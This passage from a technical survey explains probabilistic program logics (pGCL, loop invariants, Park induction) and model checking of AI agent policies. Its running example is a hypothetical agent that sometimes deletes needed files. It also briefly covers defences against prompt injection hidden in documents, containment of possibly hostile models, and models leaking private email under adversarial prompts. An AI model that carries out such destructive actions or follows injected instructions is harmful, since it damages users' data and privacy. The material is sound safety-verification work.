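Kozen also proved that this backward calculation agrees with his earlier forward one. For the folder agent on a quiet server, the forward calculation gives *tidied* with probability 14/15 and *lost* with probability 1/15, and averaging f over these outcomes gives 1/15. The backward calculation starts with f, works towards the start of the program, and gives the same average, along with the average for every other starting state.

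### The rules of pGCL

The usual language for this work is pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language. It has seven constructs, each with one backward rule. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) gives six of the rules. The seventh, for nondeterministic choice, appears in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026).

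| Program C | Effect | wp(C, f) |
|---|---|---|
| skip | does nothing | f |
| x := e | gives x the value of e | f with e in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | runs C₁, then C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) |
| {C₁} [p] {C₂} | runs C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C₂, f) |
| if (b) {C₁} else {C₂} | runs C₁ if b is true, otherwise C₂ | wp(C₁, f) where b is true, wp(C₂, f) where it is false |
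| {C₁} □ {C₂} | runs either one, with no odds | the smaller of wp(C₁, f) and wp(C₂, f) |
| while (b) {C₁} | repeats C₁ as long as b is true | the least solution of X = Φ(X), explained below |

The rule for nondeterministic choice takes the smaller value, which is the worst case when f measures something good. When f measures damage, the worst case is the larger value. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) also takes the larger value, but there a high f is good and the choices are made in the user's favor.

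With s = 0 for *working*, 1 for *tidied* and 2 for *lost*, the folder agent on a quiet server is this program:

```
s := 0;
while (s = 0) {
  { s := 1 } [0.7] { { s := 2 } [1/6] { skip } }
}
```

The inner choice splits the 0.3 chance of not succeeding into 0.05 for a deletion and 0.25 for a harmless failure. Let f be 1 if s = 2 and 0 otherwise. The calculation for a single attempt starts with the inner choice. The value of f is 1 after "s := 2" and still 0 after "skip", so its expected value for the inner choice is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6. The expected value for the outer choice is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05.

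Loops are harder to handle because we can't always tell from the program text how many times they will run. Let X be any guess at the loop's preexpectation, and let Φ(X) be the function obtained by unfolding the loop once. Φ(X) equals f in states where the loop has ended and wp(C₁, X) in states where it continues. Unfolding the loop doesn't change its true preexpectation, so the true preexpectation satisfies X = Φ(X), which makes it a fixed point of Φ. Φ can have several fixed points, and the true preexpectation is the least of them. Applying Φ repeatedly to the constant 0 approaches this least fixed point, just as value iteration does. The logic is meant to prove statements about the limit without computing it.

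### Why an invariant gives an upper bound

In this setting, a loop invariant is a function I from states to numbers instead of a condition. For the folder agent, let I be 1/15 while the agent is trying, 1 if a needed file is lost and 0 if the folder is tidied. One pass from *working* gives

0.7 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/15 = 1/15,

so Φ(I) = I. In particular, a pass never raises I on average. That is enough to prove that the risk is at most 1/15, the same number that the equations gave in the model checker.

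The general rule, known as Park induction, is that if Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then wp(loop, f) ≤ I in every state. The proof starts from the constant 0, which is at most I everywhere. Φ preserves order, so Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I), and Φ(I) ≤ I by assumption, so Φ(0) ≤ I. The same argument gives Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ I, and so on for every further application. The limit of this sequence is wp(loop, f), so it is also at most I. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Aiming Low Is Harder* that this rule is convenient because one application of Φ is enough to verify the bound, however long the loop may run.

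If we replace 1/15 with the looser bound 0.1, one pass gives 0.075, which is lower, so 0.1 is also a valid bound. Optimistic value iteration tests its guesses the same way. In larger programs, the check can fail even for a true bound, because I must also be right in all the intermediate states.

The proof also depends less on the exact probabilities than the Markov chain seemed to. If an attempt deletes a needed file with probability d and fails harmlessly with probability r, the check becomes d + r/15 ≤ 1/15, or 15d + r ≤ 1. The probabilities can vary between attempts and depend on what happened before, without requiring extra states, as long as every attempt satisfies this inequality. For example, if d rises to 0.06 after an error message, the agent's risk of deleting a needed file is still at most 1/15 provided r is then no more than 0.1.

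If the server's condition is unknown, the loop body becomes a nondeterministic choice (□) between an attempt on a quiet server and an attempt on a busy one. When the rule for □ takes the larger of the two values, 1/5 satisfies the invariant condition, which proves the worst-case result from the previous section.

### Lower bounds need more

Proving that the agent tidies the folder with probability at least 90% requires a lower bound on that probability. Reversing the inequalities in the upper-bound rule is unsound, because I ≤ Φ(I) does not always imply I ≤ wp(loop, f).

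The simplest counterexample is "while (true) {skip}". Let f be the constant 1, so that wp is the probability that the loop ends, which is 0. The loop continues in every state and a pass changes nothing, so Φ(X) = X for every X. Every function is therefore a fixed point, and the test doesn't distinguish the least one from the others. The constant 1 passes, and so does the constant 1,000. An agent that waits for a server that never comes back runs this loop, and the reversed rule would "prove" that the agent finishes its work.

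Hark and colleagues show that the rule can fail even when a loop is certain to end. In their example, each pass flips a fair coin. On heads the loop ends, and on tails it adds 1 to b. A variable k counts the passes and affects nothing else. The expected final value of b is its starting value plus 1, but the function b + 1 + 2ᵏ (for states in which the loop is still running) also passes the test. The term 2ᵏ becomes zero when the loop ends, but until then it doubles with every pass while the chance of a further pass halves, so its average never falls.

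Hark and colleagues repair the rule with conditions from the optional stopping theorem, a result in probability theory about when a fair game stays fair if the player may choose when to quit. The loop body must end with probability 1, and f and I must be finite everywhere. If I ≤ Φ(I), then I is a lower bound provided that one of these conditions also holds:

- For each starting state there is a fixed maximum number of passes, and applying Φ to I any number of times gives finite values.
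- The expected number of passes is finite, I equals f wherever the loop has ended, Φ(I) is finite, and the expected size of the change in I during one pass never exceeds some constant.
- The loop ends with probability 1, and both f and I stay below some constant.

In the coin example, the expected change in the false bound is 1 + 2ᵏ, which grows without limit as k increases. The folder agent meets the last condition, since f and I never exceed 1 and the chance of still trying after k attempts is 0.25ᵏ. Its risk is therefore also at least 1/15, so it is exactly 1/15. Because the loop is certain to end, the agent tidies the folder with probability 14/15, or about 93%, which satisfies the requirement.

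Hark and colleagues proved their rule for programs without nondeterministic choices and left the general case open. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) later extended the rule to loops with nondeterministic choices.

### Any number of folders

The real gain over model checking appears when a program has no fixed size. Suppose the agent must tidy n folders one after another and stops as soon as it deletes a needed file:

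```
while (n > 0 and lost = 0) {
  { n := n - 1 } [0.7] { { lost := 1 } [1/6] { skip } }
}
```

Take as the invariant 1 if a file is lost, and 1 − (14/15)ⁿ otherwise. With no folders left and nothing lost, this is 0, as it should be. While the agent is working, one pass gives

0.7 × (1 − (14/15)ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.05 + 0.25 × (1 − (14/15)ⁿ) = 1 − 0.7 × (14/15)ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.25 × (14/15)ⁿ.

Since 0.7 = 0.75 × 14/15, the right-hand side equals 1 − (14/15)ⁿ, the value before the pass. This proves the formula for every n. The risk is about 50% for ten folders and about 75% for twenty. To keep it below 5% for twenty folders, the risk for a single folder would have to fall from 6.7% to about 0.26%.

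A model checker can compute the answer for twenty folders or twenty thousand, but each n is a separate model, so no number of checks proves a result for all n. The formula in this example is easy to guess by multiplying 14/15 by itself, because the folders are alike. The proof method also works when they differ. Probabilities in pGCL may depend on the state, so the odds could change with n, and the same one-pass check would apply to a different invariant.

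Such logics also handle costs. Basgöze and colleagues include a statement cost(r), which adds r to the preexpectation. If the body of the single-folder loop starts with cost(1), the invariant 4/3 shows that the agent needs at most 4/3 attempts on average, since 1 + 0.25 × 4/3 = 4/3.

### Limits on automation

None of the rules explains how to find an invariant. The formula 1 − (14/15)ⁿ was easy to guess, but a program with nested loops and a dozen variables may need an invariant that nobody can guess.

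No general method can remove this difficulty. In *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard*, Kaminski and Katoen (2014) studied how hard it is to decide whether an expected outcome lies above or below a given number. If it lies above, a computer can confirm this by following every sequence of random outcomes for more and more steps and adding up the contributions of the runs that have ended, until the total exceeds the number. If the expected outcome doesn't lie above the number, the computation never stops. This makes the question as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

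Upper bounds are harder still, because a finite part of the computation never rules out a large contribution from runs that are still going. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) places the question one level above the halting problem, so even an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide every case. Whether a randomized program ends with probability 1 on a given input is at the same level, whereas if an ordinary program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that.

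Upper bounds are thus easier to prove than lower bounds once an invariant is known, but harder to decide without one, because the difficulty lies in finding the invariant and in comparing two functions in infinitely many states. This difficulty does not arise for programs with finitely many states, such as the single-folder agent, for which a model checker can in principle always find the answer.

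A true bound could still lack a proof if the notation is too weak to express the invariant. Batz and colleagues defined a formal language of functions that avoids this problem. If f can be written in the language, then so can wp(C, f), for every program C in pGCL without nondeterministic choice. The preexpectation of a loop is a fixed point of Φ, so it is always an invariant for an upper bound, and the language can express it. Proving the bound then requires checking one inequality between two expressions. Logicians call such a system relatively complete because it is complete apart from this arithmetic, which is undecidable in general. Stephen Cook proved the corresponding result for Hoare's logic in 1978.

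The result's main value is reassurance. Its expressions encode sequences of numbers as single numbers, and even a simple program can have an irrational probability of ending, such as the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

### Programs with memory, and pairs of programs

The folder program reduces all files to two variables. Real code works on linked data in memory, where changing one item can affect another. Separation logic handles this for ordinary programs. Its distinctive connective is used to say that two properties hold in separate parts of memory. Under its frame rule, a proof about the part a program touches can be reused without rechecking the rest.

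In *Quantitative Separation Logic*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2019) combined separation logic with preexpectations and kept the frame rule. In one example, which is close to the folder agent, a procedure should delete a tree of n items, but at each item it fails with probability p to continue to the items below. They prove that it deletes everything with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For a tree of 100 items, this bound guarantees a 90% chance of full deletion only if p is below about 0.00105. In another example, a program reverses a list but drops each element with probability 1/2, and the expected length of the result is at most half the original length.

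Relational logics compare two programs, or two runs of the same program. Suppose a new version of the folder agent deletes a needed file with probability 0.03 instead of 0.05 and succeeds with probability 0.72 instead of 0.7. We can show that the new version is no riskier by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each attempt and using it for both versions. Below 0.03, both delete a needed file. Between 0.03 and 0.05, the old version deletes one and the new version succeeds. From 0.05 to 0.75 both succeed, and above that both fail harmlessly. Whenever the new version deletes a needed file, the old one does too, so the new version's risk can't be higher. Mathematicians call this pairing of random outcomes a coupling. This proof doesn't require an invariant or the value of either risk.

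### Automated provers

Once an invariant is available, software can do much of the checking. To verify Φ(I) ≤ I, a prover computes the preexpectation of the loop body and uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a state in which the inequality fails. If no such state exists, the bound is proved. These solvers work best with linear arithmetic, and a formula such as (14/15)ⁿ needs additional axioms about powers.

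The expressions tend to become very large. Basgöze and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that goes through an array of N numbers and, for each positive one, flips a coin to decide whether to set x to 0. The expected final value of x is its initial value halved once for every positive entry. Caesar, a leading prover, essentially lists every combination of positive and non-positive entries, which gives 2ᴺ cases. For N = 3 there are eight cases but only four different answers, because only the number of positive entries matters.

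Their remedy is the typed extended decision diagram, whose inner nodes test conditions such as whether the first entry is positive and whose end points contain expressions such as x/4. Branches that lead to the same continuation share it, so for this program the diagram grows with the square of N. A solver also removes branches whose conditions contradict each other, which reduced the diagram for another of their programs from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. Their tool verified a network protocol with 25 participants and array programs with hundreds of entries, where the previous limit was 5 in both cases. It also supports nondeterministic choices and costs.

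Provers can also help choose a policy. The user supplies a program with nondeterministic choices and sufficiently strong invariants, and the method in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* adds conditions that exclude every choice that would break the bound. If the folder agent could decide when to make an attempt, the invariant 1/15 would rule out attempts on a busy server, because they raise the value. Batz and colleagues applied the method to Nim against an opponent who moves at random, and obtained a program that wins with probability at least 2/3.

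### What the logic offers a language-model agent

The code around a language model is an ordinary software loop that calls the model, reads the chosen action, runs a tool and checks whether to continue. Nobody can write the model itself as a short pGCL program, but if each call to it is modeled as a random choice with assumed probabilities, the rules apply to the whole loop.

This lets developers judge a code change before anyone runs it. Suppose a developer adds a check that blocks 80% of the harmful deletions and lets the agent try again. The chance of a loss in one attempt then falls to 0.01, and that of a harmless failure rises to 0.29. The new invariant is 1/71, since 0.01 + 0.29/71 = 1/71. The risk falls to 1.4% for one folder and to about 25% for twenty.

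*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that classical verification doesn't transfer directly to agents, because prompts specify their behaviour and their execution is random. Preexpectations handle the randomness but not the prompts, because no rule derives a probability such as 0.05 from the wording of an instruction.

An agent rarely sees the full state. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) provides a preexpectation calculus for programs that act on beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states they might be in. The calculus could describe a folder agent that has to infer whether the server is busy.

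Few published papers try to apply these logics to language-model agents, and none appears to contain a preexpectation proof that bounds how often such an agent fails. The closest work uses only parts of the method.

*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) comes closest to this approach. It models a system that writes code and has it verified. A run passes through four stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed stage is repeated. The expected number of attempts is 4/δ, or about 5.1 for δ = 0.78, a success rate reported for one of the stages. The analysis uses a Markov chain, but a loop invariant, the number of stages left divided by δ, would prove the same result. The weak point is the assumption that δ is the same for every attempt at every stage.

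Other researchers have given agent programs a precise meaning without calculating failure probabilities. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small language for composing agents that includes random choice, but its proofs cover only the deterministic case, where the model runs at temperature zero. For example, they show that an agent limited to 20 steps at one cent per call costs at most 20 cents. A preexpectation could add the average cost, which is 1.33 cents for the single-folder agent. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) treats a workflow of model calls as a probabilistic program whose result is a distribution over answers. The system estimates this distribution by running the workflow several times and weighting each run by a score. In one example with five runs, three produced the same wrong function, but the scores gave the one correct answer a weight of 0.99988. The weights depend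 on how good the scoring is, and the system proves no bounds on them.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a relational property of agents, meaning one that compares runs. Their language treats every model response as a random sample that depends on the conversation so far, and it labels data as secret or untrusted. The theorem, checked by computer, shows that if runs differ only in data with a given label, the difference can't affect the distribution of results that lack the label, except through whether the run ends. It covers agents that write and execute their own code. In a test on banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. For the folder agent, a theorem of this kind could rule out a loss caused by a malicious instruction hidden in a document, but not one caused by the agent's own mistake.

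A stricter approach uses no probabilities. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, assuming that the model may return any action. In pGCL, this would be a nondeterministic choice over all available actions. They proved that the framework never lets a forbidden action through, provided that every effect on the outside world passes through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects an agreed contract, and a checker refuses calls without a valid proof. Both guarantees hold even if the model is careless or hostile. They are better than any probabilistic bound when the code can recognise the forbidden action, for instance because needed files are marked. If the files are unmarked, the code can't distinguish a harmful deletion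 from a useful one, and the most anyone can prove is a bound that depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for specifying and certifying the behaviour of language-model systems. A Lumos program describes a distribution of prompts. It stores related concepts or questions in a graph, draws a random part of the graph, and turns it into text or images. In a test for harmful conversations, the nodes are questions, the edges connect questions with similar meanings, and a random path becomes a multi-turn conversation. Lumos runs the model on many independent prompts, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

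The vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe driving advice for right turns in rainy weather with a probability of at most 10%. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence.

Lumos programs are probabilistic programs with a formal semantics, but the certificate comes from running them rather than from a proof about their source code. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantee attainable in practice, because methods that analyse a network's parameters don't scale to current models. That may be right for the model's own output, but Moon and Varshney's result shows that stronger guarantees are possible for the code around the model.

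The two kinds of guarantee could be combined. If 50 out of 1,000 sampled attempts delete a needed file, the usual 95% interval for the chance of deletion runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. The invariant becomes 0.065/0.75, or about 8.7% per folder, if we replace 0.05 with the upper end of that interval and keep the chance of a harmless failure at 0.25. The logic extends the estimate from one attempt to the whole loop, so the result has the same 95% confidence and depends on the same assumption that real folders resemble the sampled ones.

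*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt meets a given condition. Instead of sampling responses, it uses the probabilities the model assigns to token sequences, and the bounds can differ only because of sequences it has not yet examined. This can reveal rare violations that sampling would probably miss. But the bounds apply to a single prompt, and an agent's prompt changes after every step, so a proof about the whole loop would need bounds that hold for every prompt the agent might meet.

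## Checking an agent's policy in a modelled environment

The probabilities in the folder model describe the agent and the file server together, so someone has to estimate how the agent behaves before calculating anything. If the agent is a trained network or a language model, the modeller can instead describe only the environment, as an MDP that leaves the agent's choice of actions open. A program then queries the real agent for its action in each state, and these actions turn the MDP into an induced chain that a model checker can analyse.

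### Building the chain from the agent's answers

Suppose the folder agent can now see whether the server is quiet or busy, and can choose to make an attempt or wait. Attempts have the same odds as before. The run starts on a quiet server, and after every step that does not end the run, the server is quiet or busy with probability 1/2 each. The *working* state therefore splits into two, one for a quiet server and one for a busy server.

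Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present a tool that builds induced chains for language models. It combines three functions. An encoder I turns a state into a prompt, which for the folder agent could describe the server's condition and ask for one of the two actions. The language model f turns the prompt into text. A parser O looks for an action in the text, and uses a default action or reports an error if it finds none. Together they form a policy:

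π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The tool starts in the initial state and queries the model for an action. It looks up which states that action can lead to in the MDP, adds them to the chain with their probabilities, and queries the model again in each new state. When no new states appear, it passes the chain to Storm. The tool queries the folder agent only twice, because no decisions remain once the folder is tidied or a file is lost.

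Suppose the agent's policy is to always make an attempt. Let q be its risk on a quiet server, b its risk on a busy one, and m the average of the two. Then q = 0.05 + 0.25m and b = 0.1 + 0.5m, which gives q = 0.08 and b = 0.16. The table compares this policy with two others.

| The agent's answers | Ever loses a needed file | Tidies the folder | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| always attempt | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
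| attempt when quiet, wait when busy | 0.067 | 0.933 | 1.67 |
| always wait | 0 | 0 | never ends |

The tool queries the network once for each reachable state and does not analyse its internal arithmetic, so the number of layers or parameters affects only how long each query takes. According to Gross and Spieker's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, methods that do analyse this arithmetic can handle continuous states and infinitely many starting points, but do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

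The language-model tool extends COOL-MC, which Dennis Gross and three colleagues introduced in 2022. COOL-MC connects Storm to policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with numerical rewards. It can also examine which inputs drive a policy's decisions. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy that reached the highest possible survival probability in a model of sepsis treatment. The analysis showed that the policy relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition. The survival probability alone would not have revealed this weakness, which could matter for patients who respond differently from those in the model.

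In a study of bridge maintenance, *COOL-MC* (2026) reports a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under a trained policy. It also recommends using small models to debug policies trained in large or continuous environments. The probabilities then apply only to the small model, but faulty behaviour found there may well occur outside it too.

### Conditions on the agent and the environment

The environment must have finitely many states and actions, so a modeller has to divide continuous quantities, such as position or temperature, into steps.

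The policy must also be memoryless. Most language-model agents are not, because each new prompt contains the conversation so far. A modeller could include the conversation in the state, but then nearly every step would lead to a new state. Gross and colleagues avoid the problem by writing a fresh prompt for each state. Their result therefore applies to an agent that makes each decision without a record of earlier ones.

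Finally, the same prompt must always produce the same answer, or the probabilities of the possible answers must be known. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds and ran the models on their own machine. If the deployed agent samples tokens with different seeds, it may follow a different policy from the one they checked.

These conditions may help explain why such checks are rare. None of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to a language-model agent's plans, although some researchers outside their review have checked models estimated from recorded runs.

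### Five small language models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three standard tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the third, a stock trader must not run out of both money and shares. For comparison, the researchers trained a small network on each task by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of failure.

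| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 0 | 0.98 | no result |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, effectively 4 billion | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

In Frozen Lake, four of the language models did hardly better than an agent that moves at random, which falls into a hole with probability about 0.986. The trained network did about as well as possible. The equations for this grid show that no policy reaches the frisbee with probability above 14/17 (about 0.82), so the best policy falls into a hole with probability 3/17 (about 0.18).

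Mistral's zero, the best-looking result in the column, may come from a policy that answers "up" every time, which would never fall in but would never reach the frisbee either. Its chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which fits such a policy. The agent starts in the top row, where "up" runs into the border and a slip moves it left or right, so it would stay in the four cells of that row forever. Each corner cell has two possible next positions and each middle cell has three, which makes 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions.

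An agent can sometimes meet a requirement that only rules out bad outcomes by doing nothing. Of the three folder agents in the table above, the one that always waits has the lowest risk of losing a file. The until operator solves this problem by including the goal in the requirement. In Frozen Lake, the probability of ¬water U frisbee (reaching the frisbee without first falling in the water) is about 0.82 for the best policy and 0 for one that always answers "up".

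The other zeros need the same caution. A trader who starts with money and never buys a share cannot go bankrupt. In the taxi task, the language models' chains had 6 or 11 states, each with a single transition, so the taxi followed one fixed route with no random events. The prompt gave the position and fuel level but did not mention passengers, and a taxi that carries no passengers can still pass. DeepSeek-R1 also gave two invalid answers in this task, so its zero depends partly on how the parser handled them.

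Most of the computing time was spent generating the language models' answers. The trained networks' chains took at most 5 seconds to build and check. Mistral's took between half a second and 8 seconds, but the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. It exceeded the five-hour limit on the trading task, where Llama took about 11 minutes for 691 states.

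Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the method works and did not tune their prompts. All five models are also far less capable than those of 2026, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often current agents fail.

### Policies that choose at random, and teams of agents

If a policy chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, the chain can include them. Gross and Spieker compute each transition as a weighted sum over the actions,

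P̂(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.

Suppose the folder agent always makes an attempt on a quiet server, but on a busy one it waits with probability 0.8 and makes an attempt with probability 0.2. A step on a busy server then loses a file with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the risk over the whole run is 6/85, or about 7.1%. COOL-MC originally followed only the most likely action in each state, which would give 6.7%, the risk for an agent that always waits on a busy server.

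Following only the most likely actions can produce a much larger error. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. Following only the most likely actions gives a collision probability of 0, but the full calculation gives 1. The network probably assigns every action at least a small probability, so a collision is certain to happen eventually in an endless game, even if it is unlikely at any one step. The result would be 1 whether the typical collision came after ten steps or ten million, so limiting the number of steps would make it more useful. In another game, Gross and Spieker set a limit of 100 steps, and both methods gave 0.84.

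The full calculation also removes much of the saving from exploring only reachable states. In all four experiments, the chain had as many states as the full MDP. For Crazy Climber, it had 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the computation took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half. Checking the full MDP without any policy took 0.4 seconds, but gives only a bound that applies to every policy. In the road-crossing game Freeway, for instance, the best possible probability of reaching the other side was 1, while the trained policy reached it with probability 0.7.

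The same formula could also apply to a language model that answers with a single word. The probability of an action would be the total probability of all texts the parser maps to that action. Gross and colleagues could not try this in 2025 because Ollama, the program that ran their models, did not provide token probabilities.

Checking a team of agents that take turns requires only a small change to the single-agent method. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, adds a state variable that records whose turn it is. A wrapper reads this variable and gets the action from the corresponding agent, so the team can be treated as a single policy.

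In a simplified Pokémon battle between two trained agents, each with 5 health points left and no healing potions, the first wins with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.66. With 20 health points and one potion each, the Markov chain produced by the agents' policies has 6,720 states, whereas the full model has more than 31 million and did not fit into memory. Even this way, a complete battle was too large to analyse within 24 hours. In a coin-collecting game for three agents, which ends when two of them collide, the probability of a collision was 0.36, which would be hard for a designer to learn from the agents' individual rewards.

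The method also handled more than 100 agents in a simple gambling game, while a check of the full model ran out of memory at 24. But the chain for 100 agents has 100 states with one transition each, so it involved no randomness. The result shows that the wrapper can manage many agents, but does not show whether the method can handle complicated interactions among them. When agents choose at random, the method follows only the most likely action, which risks the same kind of error as in Crazy Climber.

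### Text output without an environment

A Markov chain can also describe how a language model generates text. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token. The chain does not include the environment, so the result applies to the generated text, not to what happens when a program acts on it.

The full chain would be enormous, because each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, therefore keep only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k. A single transition carries the remaining probability to an end state. A separate program scores each text, for example for its mood or its use of gendered words, and PCTL formulas refer to these scores.

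In one test, the models added five tokens to "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral, the probability of reaching a text with a male bias was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for a female bias. Each calculation involved more than 250,000 states and took over 13 hours. Another test used the opening words of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*. The larger of two Gemma models had a 0.33 probability of continuing with text very close to the original, and the smaller one had a probability of 0.06.

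These results are exact only for the shortened chain, though Gross and colleagues describe them simply as exact. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other two thirds goes to the end states, where the calculation counts no biased text. The reported 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound, and the true value could be much higher. BEAVER, described in the previous section, gives both a lower and an upper bound.

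### Computing a policy from the model

A model checker can also choose the policy, since PRISM and Storm can output the actions that achieve the best probability in the model.

The designer must state the right goal. If the folder agent only has to minimise the chance of losing a file, always waiting is optimal. If it has to maximise the probability of ¬lost U tidied, the best policy is to make attempts when the server is quiet and wait when it is busy, which succeeds with probability 14/15. This policy takes 1.67 steps on average, compared with 1.4 for a riskier one, so a designer who values speed might choose the riskier policy.

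In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues computed policies for a drone that searches a grid for objects and brings them to a depot. They started with a fixed program that sweeps the grid row by row and returns to recharge when the battery falls below a set level. They then used PRISM to find when the drone should recharge to minimise the expected mission time. Under the optimal policy, the drone recharges when it is near its base, without waiting for the battery to run low. In one layout, this reduced the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 units and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. Across all six layouts, the expected time fell by roughly 40 to 60%.

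The comparison probably makes the computed policy look better than it is, because each model contained the exact positions of the objects, and the policy could time its recharging around them. When Giaquinta and colleagues used PRISM to choose the search path as well, they recognised that the best search would fly straight to the objects, so they removed the positions from the model. The policy then has to search for the objects. If k objects remain and n cells are unexplored, the drone finds an object in the next unexplored cell with probability k/n.

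Giaquinta and colleagues also built a safety rule into the model by removing every move after which the drone could not get home on its remaining battery. On a five-by-four grid with two objects, this rule and a simplified return flight cut the number of states from about 24 million to 12 million. With two drones on a four-by-four grid, the optimal policy sends both to search at first. After they recharge, only one cell is left to search, so the second drone's flight adds nothing. When the drones were given the option of staying at the base, the new policy used that option.

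### Language models that write policies

A language model is slow to query and may answer the same query differently each time, but it can write a fixed policy that runs quickly. A checker can then verify that policy before anyone uses it.

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) asked language models for policies that work in many related environments. In their main test, a robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. For example, the robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each with probability at least 0.7.

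The language model writes an ordered list of rules. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal, does not hit a wall, and cannot make the robot slip into the obstacle's path. The robot follows the first rule that allows a move in its current state. If that rule allows several moves, PRISM checks the list against the worst choice, so a verified list is safe whichever allowed move the robot makes.

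When a list fails, the language model receives the computed probabilities, the states where runs most often go wrong, and the rule responsible. The system withholds the optimal action because the model might copy single decisions instead of improving the rule. After several rounds, a search program makes small edits, such as dropping a rule or adding a condition. For each new map, the system first checks its existing lists with interval iteration and requests a new list only if none passes.

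Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 on small grids passed on 91% of new random grids and 89% of new grids with regular layouts, many of them much larger. Policies from reinforcement learning passed on 77% of the random grids and 60% of the regular ones. Feedback from the checker clearly helped on the random grids, where lists written without it, under the same limits on the number of attempts, passed on 77%.

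Much of the success came from features such as "closer" and "risky", which Arya and colleagues wrote by hand. Decision trees with these features passed on 58% of the random grids, compared with about 1% for trees that used only raw positions.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took about 13 minutes. On the grids, computing a policy for a single map with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list, so a list saves time once it has been used on several maps.

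In a version of Pac-Man that limited the probability of being caught to 0.56, no policy passed in games longer than 20 moves. For games of 50 moves, the lowest achievable probability was only 0.009 below the limit, so only a nearly optimal policy could pass. When no stored or new list passes, the system postpones the task or, if the requirement allows it, computes a policy for that one case. It never uses an unverified list, but this protects the robot only if the model of the map is correct, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge.

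In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of a small neural network directly, without training it. This is possible because simple networks can express exact rules. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers f and c, relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Further neurons combine such tests into rules like "if there are at least three units of fuel and two passengers, go east".

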